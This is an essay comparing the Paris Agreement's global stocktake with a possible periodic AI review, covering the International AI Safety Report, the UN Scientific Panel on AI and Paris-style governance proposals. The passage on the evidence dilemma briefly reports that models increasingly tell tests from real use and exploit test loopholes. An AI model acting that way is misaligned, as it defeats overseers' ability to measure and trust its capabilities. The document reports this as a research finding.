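# A global AI stocktake built on indicators instead of an end goal

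## How the Paris Agreement's stocktake works, and what AI lacks

A global stocktake is a periodic international review of how the world as a whole is doing on a shared problem. Governments hold one to inform their next round of national promises. The best-known example is part of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, whose 195 parties include nearly every country and the European Union. The first Paris stocktake ended in 2023 and the second opened in November 2026.

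Governments could also hold a regular stocktake for AI, in which they review what the most capable systems can do, how often they cause harm, and how well companies and public bodies guard against that harm, and then revise their commitments. But the Paris stocktake measures the world's progress against a limit on global warming, and governments have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. How much of the procedure would work without such a limit depends on what each step contributes.

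### Pledge, review, new pledge

Nobody assigns a country its share of the work under the Paris Agreement. Each government writes its own undertaking, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and which most people call a pledge. The results vary a good deal. At a UN meeting in June 2025, recorded in UNFCCC's *Second annual global stocktake dialogue* (2025), the United Kingdom presented a cut in emissions of at least 81% from the 1990 level by 2035, and New Zealand one of 51–55% from the 2005 level. Singapore named a ceiling of 45 to 50 million tonnes in 2035. Nepal counted its cut of 26.79% from what it would otherwise expect to emit, and made most of its reductions conditional on foreign support. (UNFCCC stands for the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Its secretariat publishes under the same initials.)

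The treaty does fix the schedule. A pledge lasts ten years, but governments update it every five, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). The pledges due in 2025 run to 2035, those due in 2030 will run to 2040, and each has to go further than the one before. The stocktakes fall in between, in 2023, 2028 and so on. They are needed because each of the 195 parties chooses its own contribution, so the total isn't set in advance and someone has to work it out.

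Governments don't keep strictly to the timetable. They had fourteen months between the end of the first stocktake and the 10 February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and most of them missed it. In *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025), the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American nonprofit, counted only 30 new pledges by 9 September 2025. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had made new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a negotiating paper from that month's climate conference.

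### The first stocktake, from 2021 to 2023

The legal basis for the global stocktake is Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, which UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023) reprints along with the later rules. Governments must periodically assess their "collective progress" towards the treaty's long-term goals, first in 2023 and every five years after that. The outcome "shall inform" them as they update their pledges "in a nationally determined manner", so each government decides for itself how to respond to the findings. The goals, set out in Article 2, are to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C, to adapt to the effects of climate change, and to steer finance towards low-emission development.

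Article 14 left the method open, and governments took three years to agree on one. They adopted it as decision 19/CMA.1 in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. (The CMA is the yearly meeting of the Paris Agreement's parties, held during the COP, the UN's annual climate conference.) A stocktake consists of a collection of information, a technical assessment and a political phase called the consideration of outputs. Reviewers consider information "at a collective level", and their outputs must have "no individual Party focus", so a stocktake can report that the world is behind schedule without singling out any country.

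Collection of material began in November 2021, according to Winkler and Akhtar's *Key findings from the Technical Dialogue of the first Global Stocktake* (2023). The material came from national reports, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science), and from submissions by governments, international organisations and outside groups. The secretariat was responsible for condensing it into reports on four subjects: emissions and efforts to cut them, adaptation, the overall effect of the national pledges, and finance. The report on the pledges matters most here because it combines 195 separate pledges into one figure.

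The technical phase consisted of three meetings between June 2022 and June 2023. Harald Winkler and Farhan Akhtar ran them as co-facilitators, one from a developing and one from a developed country, as the rules require. Delegates discussed the evidence with experts in round tables and workshops, and did not negotiate a text. Better Climate Governance (2024), which draws on many hours of observation and interviews with a dozen participants, reports that the facilitators took seriously an instruction to keep the process flexible and to learn as they went.

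Winkler and Akhtar then wrote up the discussions themselves, and governments did not negotiate the wording. Their report, UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake*, was published in September 2023 with 17 key findings. Climate Action's *Implementation must accelerate, to make progress towards the Paris Agreement Goals* summarises the general message: there had been progress on every topic, but much more remained to do. The findings also included good practices and proposals that could speed up progress.

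The stocktake ended with negotiations at the COP28 conference in Dubai, where governments adopted decision 1/CMA.5 on 13 December 2023 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, 2024). They acknowledged that they were "not yet collectively on track" towards the Paris goals, and asked countries that had not yet done so to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024 where necessary. For the next round, they encouraged pledges that cover all greenhouse gases and sectors and are consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

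In the best-known passage, paragraph 28 on energy, governments called on one another to contribute to eight global efforts, again "in a nationally determined manner". The first is to triple the world's renewable energy capacity and double the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency by 2030. Others include phasing down coal power that lacks carbon capture, cutting methane and transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Only the first has numerical targets that could be checked in 2030. The rest give a direction of change, some with a date.

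A separate decision from Katowice requires each country that submits a pledge to explain how the stocktake informed its preparation, according to C2ES's *Delivering on the Targets and Signals from the First Global Stocktake* (2026). UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026) reports that 143 parties submitted new pledges between January 2024 and 1 June 2026. Of these, 90% stated that the first stocktake had informed their pledge, and 83% gave some account of how. The decision only requires an explanation, and it is harder to establish whether the stocktake changed any pledge.

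The decision also set up an annual dialogue on how countries were using the results, another on putting them into practice, and talks on improving the procedure for next time. C2ES found that by September 2025, governments had held two of the annual dialogues without agreeing how to report on them. They were still arguing about whether the dialogue on putting the results into practice should cover only finance or everything in the decision.

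### The second stocktake

Ministers launched the second stocktake on 18 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. It will end at COP33 in 2028 and will be the last before 2030, the year many existing targets are set for (Roychowdhury, 2026, *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*). At the launch, India's environment minister asked for a review of achievements as well as gaps, with developed countries taking the lead (Gulati, 2026, *India calls for second Global Stocktake under Paris Climate Agreement*).

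The conference ended without an overall agreement. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the Turkish and Australian presidency's proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance, and many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance. A draft from three days before the end had contained an updated version of the stocktake's main result: expected warming had fallen from more than 4 °C before the Paris Agreement to about 2.6 °C if countries carry out their plans in full. Governments adopted many smaller decisions but failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain. That item goes onto the next conference's agenda, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails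 decision*.

None of this stops the stocktake, since the 2018 rules stand until governments replace them. The changes under discussion in September 2025 were mostly about logistics, such as whether to hold two or three technical meetings and who should chair the political phase. The one with real consequences concerns science, because the IPCC expects to finish the last part of its next assessment by late 2029, a year after the second stocktake ends. Roychowdhury reports that developed countries and the least developed countries want that assessment without delay, while major developing economies oppose a rushed timetable. So even a review with an agreed goal and a century of physics behind it can end before its main scientific source is complete.

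### What the temperature goal does

In a hypothetical world with two countries, one emitted 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its base year and pledges to halve that to 50. The other expects to emit 80 tonnes and pledges to emit 20% less, or 64. If both keep their pledges, they will emit 114 tonnes together. If climate models show that emissions must fall to 90 tonnes in the target year to stay within the agreed limit, the gap is 24 tonnes. The secretariat and the IPCC do the same calculation with far more countries and assumptions.

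According to the 2023 decision, fully delivering the pledges, including the parts that depend on foreign support, would cut global emissions to 5.3% below the 2019 level by 2030. On average, the pledges came to a cut of only 2%. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C "with no or limited overshoot" requires cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, so the shortfall for 2030 is around 40 percentage points. The pledges would lead to warming of 2.1–2.8 °C, compared with the goal of 1.5 °C. The UN Environment Programme calculates this kind of gap every year in its Emissions Gap Report.

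Adding up national targets takes more than a temperature limit. It also takes a common unit, which emissions have because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and scientists can express other greenhouse gases as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A British percentage and a Singaporean ceiling can therefore go into one total. The link between that total and warming is also well understood. Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted altogether, so a temperature limit translates into a fixed carbon budget. By the 2023 decision, the world had already used about four fifths of the budget that gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

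The 43% figure is partly a political choice. It depends on preferring 1.5 °C to 2 °C and on deciding what odds of missing that target are acceptable. Governments settled the first question in a treaty, so experts could then do the calculations without reopening it each time. I suspect the goal is most valuable because it moves the argument about values ahead of the measurement.

The 1.5 °C goal gives countries a common total to argue over, but it doesn't settle how much each should contribute. When delegates in Bonn asked how national pledges matched 1.5 °C, Georgia's expert replied that the limit is a collective goal and that no single pledge determines it. Norway did compare its own target with the global path, noting that its planned cut of 70–75% by 2035 exceeds the global 60%, though Norway counts from 1990 and the global path from 2019. India wanted pathways that take equity into account.

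The Paris Agreement also has a goal with no number attached, which makes it the closest precedent for AI. This goal, on adaptation, is to enhance countries' capacity to adapt, strengthen their resilience and reduce their vulnerability. Because resilience has no unit of measurement, governments at COP28 adopted a list of targets instead. Some are loose, such as "significantly reducing" water scarcity caused by climate change. Others can be counted, such as the targets for every party to have early warning systems by 2027 and a national adaptation plan or equivalent by 2030. Governments agreed that the targets were voluntary and not a basis for comparing countries, and gave themselves two years to find indicators for them. By Roychowdhury's count, 83 developing countries have now submitted adaptation plans, 60% more than at the first stocktake, but this doesn't show how much safer anyone is.

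In the secretariat's June 2026 figures on how countries said the stocktake had informed their pledges, coverage was 76% for cutting emissions and 29% for adaptation. Having a numerical target probably helps, but pledges have always been mainly about emissions, so the comparison is only weak evidence of that.

### Indicators, targets and the missing distance

People use the terms in these reviews loosely, but the differences between them matter a good deal without a temperature limit. The AI examples in the table are invented.

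| Term | Meaning | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A quantity that reviewers measure the same way each time, with a stated source and method | Warming so far, about 1.1 °C | Number of countries with a public body that tests advanced AI models |
| Target | A value that governments agree an indicator should reach by some date | Triple renewable capacity by 2030 | Thirty countries with such a body by 2030 |
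| Pledge | An undertaking that a country writes for itself | The UK's cut of at least 81% by 2035 | One government undertakes to open a testing body next year |
| Gap | What the goal or target needs, minus what countries have promised or done | A 5.3% cut in prospect for 2030, where 43% is necessary | Eighteen bodies exist, so twelve are missing |
| Collective finding | A finding about the world as a whole that names no country or company | Governments are not collectively on track | The number of testing bodies has doubled since the last review |

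An indicator can be tracked without a target, as thermometers recorded warming long before any government promised to limit it. A target can also be set without an end goal, meaning an agreed outcome such as the 1.5 °C limit. Governments could adopt a target of thirty AI testing bodies tomorrow, but they would have no end goal from which to derive that number. The 43% cut in emissions follows from the temperature limit by way of the carbon budget, whereas thirty is a round number on which diplomats might agree. Creating the twelve missing bodies would be an achievement of some kind, but the shortfall doesn't measure how far the world is from safety.

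AI has no agreed quantity for measuring how far the world is from a goal. Its obvious indicators, such as capability test scores, counts of harmful incidents and lists of institutes, do not share a unit, so they cannot be added together. Some quantities, such as computing power, can be added up, but governments have not agreed on how much would be too much, and there is no accepted formula for converting such a total into an amount of harm. It would not be enough for governments to declare that they want AI to be safe, because that goal has no scale for measuring progress. A review of AI could therefore report its indicators without a distance to a goal, for instance by showing how each has changed since the last review. Or it could measure progress against something else, such as targets for setting up testing bodies or each country's own earlier promises.

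Most of the Paris procedure would work with or without an end goal. Governments can collect information at fixed intervals, hold expert meetings on it and ask two facilitators to write a factual synthesis. They can adopt targets in a political decision, as they did for adaptation. They can oblige each country to explain how the findings informed its next pledge. The rule that each new pledge must go beyond the country's last one also carries over, but only for pledges where it is clear what going further means.

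Without an end goal, an AI stocktake cannot judge whether the world is on track. It has no counterpart to the 43% and 60% emissions cuts, or to the request that new pledges fit a 1.5 °C limit. It also cannot add up pledges, because they have no common unit, and an end goal alone would not fix that.

Collecting information is also harder without an agreed goal. The Paris Agreement's temperature limit determined what the secretariat should count, the gases that cause warming, and which changes were good. A rise in renewable capacity is welcome because it displaces emissions. A rise in what AI models can do is welcome to a hospital but worrying to whoever defends its network, and no agreement between governments settles which view should guide a review.

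## First view: report the science and judge no one

A stocktake could work without an end goal by not judging whether the world is on track. Scientists would regularly assess what AI can do, what harm it causes and how well people can prevent it, and governments would draw their own conclusions. Two international bodies already work this way, and the same computer scientist helps lead both.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) do not set out to recommend policies, and they do not grade countries or companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. He also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The panel's 40 members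 published their first report in July 2026.

### Why the co-chairs decline to recommend anything

Reporters tested this rule when the UN panel launched its report on 1 July 2026. One asked which concrete commitment the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, would push for on the concentration of computing power. Another asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. According to the UN transcript, the co-chairs declined to make either recommendation. "If we were to make policy recommendations, our work would become very politicized," Bengio said, which he thought would damage the panel's ability to supply evidence.

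His argument depends on separating truth from preferences. A model's ability to find flaws in software is a fact, even if testers struggle to establish it, while countries have different preferences about how much risk to accept in return for what the model offers. When one document deals with both, a government that dislikes the advice has a motive to dispute the facts. Bengio's example was the political wrangling over the summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. People who had seen such wrangling advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes nothing.

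The lack of an end goal strengthens this argument. Without a target like the 1.5 °C limit, an expert who said the world had fallen behind on AI safety would be deciding for everyone how much safety is enough.

Independence also saves time. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026. No government had to approve its report, and Ressa said that the members wrote it in about a month and a half.

Forty people from 37 countries had to agree on the findings, which Ressa called "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation, which moderated the text. The claims that survived are hard to dismiss, but a danger that worries only ten of the forty could shrink to a sentence or vanish, even though the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. It will also be hard for readers to tell, if the agreed level of concern is higher in 2027,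 whether the danger has grown or the scientists have come to agree about it.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC was also mostly describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, and that it didn't work. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel. He does so himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published on 23 September 2026, he spoke of "an unprecedented threat" and said AI companies lack convincing technical solutions. The rule therefore applies only to the panel's document, though a government that distrusts Bengio because of his campaigning may not trust him as co-chair.

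The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) itself makes some recommendations, though it doesn't label them as such. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the design of systems that persuade and manipulate people instead of moderating single pieces of content. The panel does avoid telling a particular government or company what to do, which is a more modest rule than giving no advice and probably an easier one to keep.

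### The case for two reports

The idea of separating science from diplomacy had competition from the start. In July 2024, while the UN was still negotiating over whether to create a panel, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford University's Martin School held a workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. The resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), starts from the claim that no single body can do the job, because the qualities governments want from an assessment conflict with each other.

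The report's scope, for example, is hard to settle because many countries, including China and France, care at least as much about gaining from AI as about its dangers. A report on risks alone may lose their support, but a report on everything takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Choosing sources is also hard, because peer review gives an assessment authority but companies hold much of the newest information and don't publish it. Independent scientists can write quickly and frankly, but governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to draft.

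Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's benefits and risks over several years, with governments closely involved in drafting it. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI, and independent scientists would control the text. The two would share advisers and staff and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

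They modeled the UN's part on the IPCC. Its scientists write long reports based on the published literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved every line cannot easily disown the result. But the process takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. An AI assessment begun in 2020 on that timetable would have appeared between 2025 and 2027, following a plan made before the release of ChatGPT.

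The paper also describes a lighter model, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply it with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues expected this model to work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee has only 31 member countries, and it does not address the economic benefits of the technology.

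The UN nevertheless chose something close to the radiation model. Its General Assembly appoints the panel's members, but according to the UN's *FAQ*, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The world did get two reports, but scientists control both, and nobody is writing the one that governments were to draft together. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a UN report by scientists alone might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

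The disagreement is about whether governments act on a finding because they trust the people who wrote it or because their own diplomats signed it. Climate policy doesn't clearly support either side, since governments sign off on IPCC reports but their national pledges still fall far short. For AI, speed seems to me more important, because a text signed by 195 governments is of little use if it describes models that everyone has stopped using.

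### The International AI Safety Report as a prototype

The annual report on advanced AI that Pouget and colleagues wanted to preserve began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a review of the science under Bengio, with an initial mandate of one year. He presented the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), in Seoul in May 2024. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and is, in its own words, a "snapshot" of a field that is not yet settled science.

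The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it brings and how people can reduce them. The report leaves out the benefits and advises policymakers to weigh those separately. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

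More than 30 people write each edition, and each goes through a fixed review. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The full draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a set of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has the final say. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy democracies) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries include China but not the United States.

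Governments can therefore comment but not veto. An adviser who disagrees can publish an objection, as Ireland's did in 2024 with a brief note calling the report's tone "excessively negative". The secretariat is shared by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent international host and considered a network of national AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, but found none ideal, and the British arrangement has continued past its first mandate.

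Yearly reports soon proved too slow. Bengio writes in the foreword to the first of two "key updates", the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) of October, that significant changes can occur within months, sometimes weeks. The update covers advances in capabilities and what they imply for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) also argue for publishing more often because abilities that would have startled people a year earlier become footnotes in product announcements, and observers lose their sense of how fast things are moving. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

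No third edition or further key update seems to have come out between February and early December 2026. The gap is odd, because the series had just published two updates in two months on the grounds that a year was too long to wait.

Others have since built on it. Researchers from universities, AI companies and governments drew on it for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists problems they want the field to work on. Two Beijing institutions have also started their own series for the World Internet Conference. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), they promise to observe and compare AI's risks every year. Governments may soon have several recurring assessments to choose from, which would help scrutiny but could make it harder to form a common picture.

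For anyone who wants to compare years, the most important change between the two full editions is the narrower scope. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues had sensible reasons for the change, since uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and the UN panel would look at the broader concerns. But a reader who wants to know whether AI systems have become more or less biased since January 2025 now has to consult a different body with different methods.

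Even a report that judges no one involves judgement about what to cover. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the 2025 edition, accepts much of the diagnosis but objects that the chapter on reducing risk deals mainly with technical measures, and that a reliable system is not the same as a safe one. A review that tracked only what engineers can do to a model would miss progress or decline in how hospitals or banks use it.

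### The UN panel's first report

The UN Scientific Panel has a firmer legal footing. The General Assembly created it and the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Each year the panel must produce a report, based on existing research, on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present it to the governments at the Dialogue. It may also publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The resolution confines the panel to civilian uses of AI, so it cannot cover lethal autonomous weapons.

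More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's proposed list in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. All members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Officials from several UN bodies provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work.

The preliminary report of July 2026 groups its findings into seven domains: the science of AI and its likely course; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. The report is far broader than the International AI Safety Report, and it covers the benefits of AI as well.

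The panel acknowledges what it cannot yet conclude. Economists don't know whether the time AI saves on single tasks will add up to faster growth, and research on jobs has mixed results. Scientists poorly understand how much AI helps people outside governments make biological weapons. Companies and governments have no common standard for measuring AI's energy and water use. The panel has listed policies, from company codes to national laws, but found little evidence of whether they work. It also lists gaps in knowledge about the AI supply chain and AI's effects on society at large.

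Some of these gaps would matter a great deal to a stocktake. Without evidence that a policy works, a count of policies only measures activity. The panel warns that common measures of a country's capacity for AI governance count investments, training programmes and institutions, but not what people learn to do with them.

The panel's next report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. The United Nations (2026) calls it the panel's first comprehensive report in its press release. That report will be the first chance to see which figures the panel repeats.

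### The evidence dilemma

Both groups describe what they call the evidence dilemma. Officials need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ressa said at the launch that policy "fails when it waits for evidence, and it fails when it acts without it".

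Research on employment shows how the delay arises. Bengio told the reporters that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes a year or two, and by the time it appears, people are using more capable systems than the ones studied. The results so far also conflict. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. A finance minister could reasonably wait for better studies, but those would also describe outdated systems.

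Waiting doesn't guarantee clearer evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become harder to test reliably before release, because they more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed.

Companies have already had to act in this situation. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no proof of danger either, but they added stronger protections when they released the models. They could do this because the precaution was a fairly small burden. A government considering whether to stop a release faces a much harder choice with the same evidence.

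The UN panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker support than it looks, because the panel cites the report for the idea and Bengio leads both. But the reasoning is sound even without that agreement.

A regular assessment can relieve part of the problem. It can't shorten the time a harm takes to appear, but it can inform ministers of discoveries sooner, which was the purpose of the key updates. It can also prepare governments for several possible futures. The 2026 edition includes scenarios and forecasts from work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and Bengio advises governments to choose policies that will work whether progress stops, continues or accelerates.

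A report of this kind also gives governments no guidance on when the evidence is good enough to act on. Supporters would answer that it shouldn't give any, because the answer depends on how much risk people are willing to bear. Their position is consistent, but it leaves governments to handle the hardest part of the decision without help.

### What the reports already measure

An AI stocktake could track five kinds of indicator: capability trends, incidents, safeguards, the capacity of public institutes that test AI, and the concentration of computing power. The table compares what the two groups already publish on each. Its entries for the *International AI Safety Report* come from the article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's update on safeguards by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), and the list of key developments at the front of the 2026 edition.

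| Kind of indicator | International AI Safety Report, October 2025 to February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Same form each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | October: software tasks of over two hours, at 50% success. February: tasks of about half an hour, done "reliably" | Length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months | No. The success rate changes, then the measure |
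| Incidents | Growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, with no total | Two databases named, with no total; counts for some single harms, such as 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year | No total to repeat |
| Safeguards | November: at least 12 companies have safety frameworks. February: 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 | Over 40 types of governance instrument | No. The same number counts different things |
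| Public institutes | No headline figure | Institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic", with no count | Nothing to repeat |
| Computing power | No headline figure | US 75%, China 15%, others 10% of the 500 largest known clusters in 2025 | First appearance; it could recur |

The first row is easy to misread. The length of software task that AI can complete depends on how often it has to succeed, and the February figure seems to use a stricter standard than the October one. By that stricter standard, tasks had grown from under 10 minutes to about half an hour within a year. A reader who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that AI had got worse at software, because the October figure was more than two hours.

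Sources also differ on starting points. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give about 10% as the best score at the start of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, while the UN panel gives 19%. Either could be a fair reading of the data available at the time, but a trend that mixes them would be wrong.

The row on safeguards can also mislead readers, though less obviously. A safety framework is a company's plan for managing severe risks as its models become more capable. The number of companies that have one is a running total, which normally rises or stays level, but the number that published or updated one this year can fall even if no company abandons its plan. If the next edition reported eight, readers would need to know which number it meant. Bengio and colleagues' November update acknowledges the wider problem, attributing the uncertainty about safeguards partly to the "limited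 availability of shared metrics" for judging performance over time.

A scientific review should use the best evidence available that year, and last year's best measure may be obsolete. Updating the methods helps a minister who wants to know what is happening now, but it is much less helpful to one who wants to know what has changed.

Liu and Yuan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, ask the second question of the new edition in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*: compared with last year, "have we become safer"? The 2026 edition lists seven key developments since 2025, which support some conclusions about change. Abilities in mathematics and coding have grown, more companies have plans for severe risks, and reliable testing has become harder. A fixed set of numbers could easily have missed the third, which is a warning, because nobody would have thought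 to include it in 2023.

The seven developments do not give an overall answer, because having more safety plans is an improvement while having less reliable tests is a setback. Even tracking each development separately requires a definition that stays the same from one edition to the next. For now, a government could learn from these reports that testing has become harder, but not whether the difficulty grew faster in 2026 than in 2025.

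## Second view: track a fixed set of indicators and tie them to pledges

Governments could agree on a short list of AI indicators and measure them at fixed intervals so that the results can be compared over time. They could then write new national pledges in response, as they do under the Paris Agreement. This would not supply the missing end goal, but the hope is that a country will find it harder to promise nothing when it has to explain its next pledge in light of published trends.

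The best argument for such a cycle is that more countries are likely to join. Governments negotiated binding emissions targets together under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the United States never ratified it. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, probably largely because each could write its own targets, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues. The same reasoning applies to AI, because the United States and China treat each other as rivals and neither is likely to accept limits that the other helped to write.

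Governments have also made commitments at four AI summits since 2023, but no accountability framework tracks progress on them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI offers to track the commitments itself. But a country can keep a promise that was too small to matter, so a record of kept promises would need indicators alongside it.

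Governments are already trying indicators without a numerical end goal in climate policy. In 2025, their work on measuring adaptation produced the Belém Adaptation Indicators. According to the decision published by UNFCCC, these will be "a source of input" to the global stocktake, partly through countries' own reports, and expert groups will develop common reporting tables. Nobody can yet tell how well this works, because the second stocktake has only just begun.

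Critics of the Paris model object that no country has to meet its own target. Countries can promise little and rely on others, and the Harvard article adds that governments may avoid criticising each other because they fear drawing attention to their own records. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, calls the agreement "meager" because it took 21 years of conferences to reach and its emissions cuts are not binding. He wants governments to start negotiating binding rules on advanced AI now, so that a text is ready when the risks become plain. A pledge cycle need not prevent that, and the history he recounts supports starting early, since governments at the first climate conference in 1995 agreed to seek stronger commitments years before scientists had reached a firm consensus.

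### Who proposes a Paris-style agreement

In *What AI Governance Demands* (July 2026), Ana Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004, gives the fullest list of what an agreement should contain. She wants common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting and shared evaluation standards. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would also protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model), set rules for sensitive sectors and require independent testing of systems that could endanger, for example, cybersecurity or biological safety. She combines the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the checks of nuclear non-proliferation because, she argues, countries that don't trust each other need verification.

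Technical and political bodies would regularly review and strengthen each part. Palacio doesn't say how often, or what the reviewers would measure. Most items on her list are rules, which don't produce a trend to track. Mandatory incident reporting is an exception, since it would generate a number every year.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper presented at the National University of Singapore, proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. Governments would phase it in, with technical assistance and special terms for developing countries. The paper concludes that separate layers for different domains of AI would be better than a single scheme. The abstract doesn't name the shared goals or describe a review, though these are the parts that governments could not copy from climate policy.

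Despite its title, the Harvard article does not design an agreement either. Its author reports that most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific body like the IPCC. The author values a broad treaty mainly as a sign that rivals can cooperate.

Some broader plans for AI governance come closer to a periodic review. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes regular public assessments of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments. The results would affect a country's reputation, making it less inclined to walk away. It also calls for "standardized risk indicators". The passages on these ideas don't list the indicators or say how often the assessments would happen, and the assessments would judge countries one by one, which the Paris stocktake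 is not allowed to do.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, New York University, 2026) sets out a 24-month process for the UN. It would end with a roadmap and six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models and another on access to AI infrastructure. Governments would negotiate these texts and submit them to the General Assembly. None of the annexes is a set of indicators, and the plan doesn't include pledges that countries later revise.

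*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which governments would hold a review conference every three years, and notes that this may still be too long. But the treaty has an end goal, to postpone superintelligence until people have developed adequate precautions, so reviewers would know what to check.

A government that liked the Paris model could therefore take the pledges from one proposal and the timetable from another, but it would have to design the measurements itself.

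### What an indicator sheet must fix

*Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing the indicators, using Brazil as the case. The researchers started with 56 indicators from a Brazilian research centre and selected 13 countries for comparison, then dropped South Africa because it had no formal AI strategy. They looked at how often each indicator appeared in the strategies, added useful ones that the list lacked, and considered which were feasible to collect, ending up with 30. They then matched these with the nine themes of Brazil's strategy in a yes-or-no grid, which showed that nobody was measuring some of the themes.

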